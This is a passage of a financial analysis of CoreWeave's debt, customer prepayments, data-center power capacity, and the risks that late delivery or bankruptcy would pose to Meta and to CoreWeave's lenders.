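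CoreWeave says it can borrow 70 to 100% of the capital expenditure for a contract, according to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that analyzes the company's loan agreements. Customers had prepaid on 70% of the year's deals, and some had paid the whole contract value up front.

CoreWeave expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. Global Data Center Hub notes that more than $3 billion of this was for equipment already in use. It says money from customers is CoreWeave's cheapest funding unless they get a discount for paying early. By comparison, CoreWeave's debt cost 7.9% on average.

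A prepayment obliges CoreWeave to provide the service later, when that customer will pay less or nothing. The prepayment also reduces how much CoreWeave can borrow. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that, where the loan terms are public, lenders subtract any money the customer has already paid when they value a contract.

Suppliers could help by letting CoreWeave pay for hardware over time. Fortune reports that in August Nvidia announced a plan with four investment firms to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure. CoreWeave hasn't said how much supplier financing it expects. Nvidia already owns nearly 13% of CoreWeave, so financing its hardware would expose Nvidia to more risk from the same company.

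Neither Meta nor CoreWeave has said that Meta will prepay. Meta could easily afford it, but the benefit might be small. Suppose Meta paid $4 billion one year early. At a 5% borrowing rate, this would cost Meta about $200 million. If CoreWeave used the money to avoid borrowing at 7%, it would save about $280 million. Together the companies would gain only about $80 million, and Meta could lose much of its $4 billion if CoreWeave went bankrupt.

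CoreWeave may not need a large prepayment from Meta. Cape Fear Advisors reports that CoreWeave expected the December loan to cover more than 90% of the related capital expenditure, which would leave less than $500 million to come from other sources.

### Power under contract and power in use

Besides money for GPUs, CoreWeave needs somewhere to install them. It measures its progress by active power, which already runs its computers, and contracted power, which it has arranged to use. The earliest figures in the table come from CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

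| | Active power | Contracted power |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.59 GW | 2.9 GW |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.5 GW | 3.7 GW |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 1.7 GW | 4.6 GW |

CoreWeave nearly tripled its active power in a year, a good record for a young company. But its contracted power grew by more gigawatts, widening the gap between them to about 2.9 GW. At the past year's pace, CoreWeave would need more than two and a half years to bring that much power online. Many of the inactive sites probably weren't due yet, so the gap doesn't mean they are late.

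CoreWeave added capacity more slowly in the second half of 2026. It added nearly 500 megawatts in the second quarter, according to The Energy Mag (2026), and about 200 in the third. It expected to have more than 1.85 gigawatts active at the end of the year. Global Data Center Hub points out that CoreWeave didn't raise this target in November, when it raised its forecasts for revenue and profit. Higher prices had improved its results more than extra capacity had.

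More than 1.3 GW of the contracted power is outside the United States, including in India, Indonesia and Spain. CoreWeave depends on others for grid connections and permits there, as it often does in the United States.

CoreWeave has missed deadlines before. In November 2025, it lowered its revenue forecast because an outside developer was late with a data center, according to Fortune (2025). It also cut its planned capital expenditure for the year from at least $20 billion to at most $14 billion, presumably in part because it had fewer finished buildings to fill. The affected customer agreed to a later schedule. Most customers would probably do the same during a shortage, because replacement machines would be hard to find.

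Little is known about CoreWeave's sites for Meta. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reports that the December loan will pay for Nvidia processors at a data center in Dalton, Georgia. The money will stay in escrow until CoreWeave needs it, so at least some of the processors for Meta had probably not arrived by early December. Neither company has published a construction schedule for the site.

Vera Rubin racks were already shipping in large numbers by then, so finishing the buildings may be harder than getting the chips. Meta's two large orders need perhaps 0.2 to 0.4 GW, no more than about 14% of the gap between contracted and active power. CoreWeave could prioritize Meta's sites if it had to choose, and it has a good reason to, because lenders have committed billions of dollars based on Meta's fees.

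### What late delivery would mean

Late delivery would mostly set back Meta's schedule, since Meta doesn't pay for machines it hasn't received, but it would cost CoreWeave's subsidiary money. If the subsidiary had drawn all $8.5 billion of the March loan at about 6.5%, it would owe roughly $45 million a month in interest, whether or not Meta was paying. It could also fail the coverage test, which applies from mid-2027 even if a site isn't ready. Cape Fear Advisors analyzed the loan agreements and found that at least one keeps the same repayment schedule even if the customer contract weakens.

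If the delay became serious enough for Meta to end the contract, the lenders would be left with GPUs and no customer. The March loan agreement treats certain setbacks to important contracts as defaults, so the lenders could probably demand repayment and take the GPUs. They might recover most of their money by renting the GPUs to someone else, if prices were still high. As Cape Fear Advisors points out, even a loan with Meta's backing depends on CoreWeave delivering the capacity.

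### What insolvency would mean

If CoreWeave went bankrupt in the United States, it would probably keep operating. Companies usually file under Chapter 11, which stops creditors from seizing assets while the company negotiates a plan to reduce its debts. CoreWeave would want to keep serving Meta because Meta's fees would be one of its most reliable sources of cash.

Meta would still face three risks:

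- **Poor service.** CoreWeave might lose engineers or delay repairs, and its landlords and power suppliers might demand payment in advance.
- **Loss of the contract.** A bankrupt company can ask the court to let it abandon a contract. If GPU rents had risen far above what Meta was paying, CoreWeave might want to rent the machines to someone else. Meta could claim damages, but it would probably have to wait with the unsecured creditors and might get back only part of the money.
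- **Loss of prepaid fees.** Meta's claim for a refund would probably also be unsecured.

Meta's risk of losing the contract is greatest when capacity is scarce, because CoreWeave could then sell the same capacity to someone else for more. CoreWeave's prices rose by nearly 40% in the third quarter, and Meta had agreed to its price in March, so Meta may already be paying less than the market rate. CoreWeave's lenders might oppose ending the contract, though, because CoreWeave would lose a customer with an AA rating.

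The lenders that financed the equipment Meta uses would be in a fairly strong position because they have the first claim on the GPUs and fees of a subsidiary that is legally separate from CoreWeave. But if CoreWeave's staff and software were no longer available, the lenders would have to hire another operator to run the machines. Meta might lease or buy the machines itself, since it has decades of experience with data centers.

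Holders of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds would be worse off, since they would share what was left after each subsidiary's lenders had been paid. Shareholders would come last. Ehsan (2026), in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*, sees the gap between the two interest rates as a sign of this repayment order.

Financial problems at one CoreWeave subsidiary can affect the rest of the company, even though the subsidiaries are separate. According to Global Data Center Hub, lenders can seek repayment from CoreWeave itself for $41.6 billion of its $46.9 billion of debt. If a large customer other than Meta stopped paying, CoreWeave might have to cover the loan of the subsidiary serving that customer, and Meta's service could suffer as a result.

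### Whether CoreWeave can manage its debt

CoreWeave's best argument is its backlog. Customers have already agreed to pay it $132.5 billion, which is 2.8 times its debt. Much of the interest it pays is also on equipment that hasn't started earning money, so its results should improve as sites open. CoreWeave expected revenue to reach an annual rate of $20 billion to $21 billion by the end of 2026, more than 50% above its revenue for the whole year.

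If money became scarce, CoreWeave could sign fewer new contracts and use the fees from existing ones to repay the loans for those contracts. Rents for older GPUs are rising, so it could probably find new customers when the contracts ended.

The main weakness in this argument is that the backlog is revenue, not profit. CoreWeave still has to buy equipment for much of it, then pay for power, buildings and staff. At the rate CoreWeave forecasts for the fourth quarter, interest would cost $4.2 billion to $4.6 billion a year. Covering that from $20 billion to $21 billion of revenue would take an operating margin of 20 to 23%. CoreWeave's adjusted margin, which leaves out share-based pay, was 10.4% in the third quarter, so the margin would have to roughly double. It had already doubled since the second quarter, but partly because of price increases that may not last. Dina quotes one analyst who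 calls CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business".

Repaying some of the newer debt also depends on future demand. The August loan lasts about five years, while the contracts behind it average about three, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*. To finish repaying the loan, CoreWeave will have to renew those contracts or find new customers. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43 to 62% of the principal due in 2027 is on debt outside the contract-backed loans. CoreWeave will have to repay that debt from what is left after its subsidiaries pay their lenders, or from new borrowing.

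CoreWeave looks able to pay its debts as long as it opens sites on time and rents stay high. It has less room for error than its backlog suggests, because a glut of GPUs or a long construction delay could leave it unable to refinance at a rate it can afford.

That risk will continue for most of Meta's contract. CoreWeave has to repay the April notes in 2031, the March loan by March 2032 and another set of bonds in July 2032, while it still owes Meta computing capacity. If it needs to refinance any of this debt, the interest rate will depend partly on what investors then expect its GPUs to earn after Meta's contract ends.
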